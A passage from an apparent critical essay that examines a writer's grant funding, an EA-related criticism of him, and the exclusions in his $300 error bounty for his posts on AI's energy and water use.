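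Masley almost certainly didn't come to these views because of the grant. He began writing about AI and the environment in early 2025, while still running EA DC, and a one-year grant that was supporting him in April 2026 is unlikely to have started that early. But there are reasons for caution even if his statement is completely accurate, because a funder can pick a writer who already agrees with it instead of telling one what to say, and a writer on a one-year grant may want another.

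Doug Belshaw, in *Oh I’m using more energy*, objects to Masley's connection with EA, not to the grant. Responding to a cheat sheet version of the environmental argument, Belshaw writes that he could point out that its author directs EA DC and "leave it there", and calls EA part of a "tech bro cult". He then engages with the argument anyway, which is more useful, since who runs EA DC doesn't affect whether the energy figures are right. Masley's statement about the grant doesn't address this kind of criticism, but he has written a separate post replying to critics of his environmental work.

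Masley also offers $300 to anyone who finds a significant error that undermines a core claim in one of his posts, whether it is a wrong number or reliance on a source that most legitimate sources contradict. He won't pay for trivial slips, mistakes he has already noted, claims that were right when he made them but are now out of date, or missing citations if he cited a legitimate source in an earlier post. He also excludes disagreements about what counts as "using" water, such as whether to include rain that falls on crops or into lakes behind hydroelectric dams.

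Most of these exclusions are sensible, but the one about water rules out a lot. Masley says that the definition is very relevant to the debate and that reasonable people take positions at both extremes, so a critic could have a good case against one of his comparisons and still not qualify. The exclusion for mistakes he has already noted also covers the unreliable calculations in the post he became known for. The bounty also doesn't cover figures that are correctly calculated but misleading, like the 1 in 38 in his post on alcohol.

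Masley decides who gets paid, and $300 doesn't pay for much checking. He should know how much work checking takes, since The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* credits him with an "exhaustive investigative effort" over Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI*, which cited water figures that were off by a factor of a thousand.
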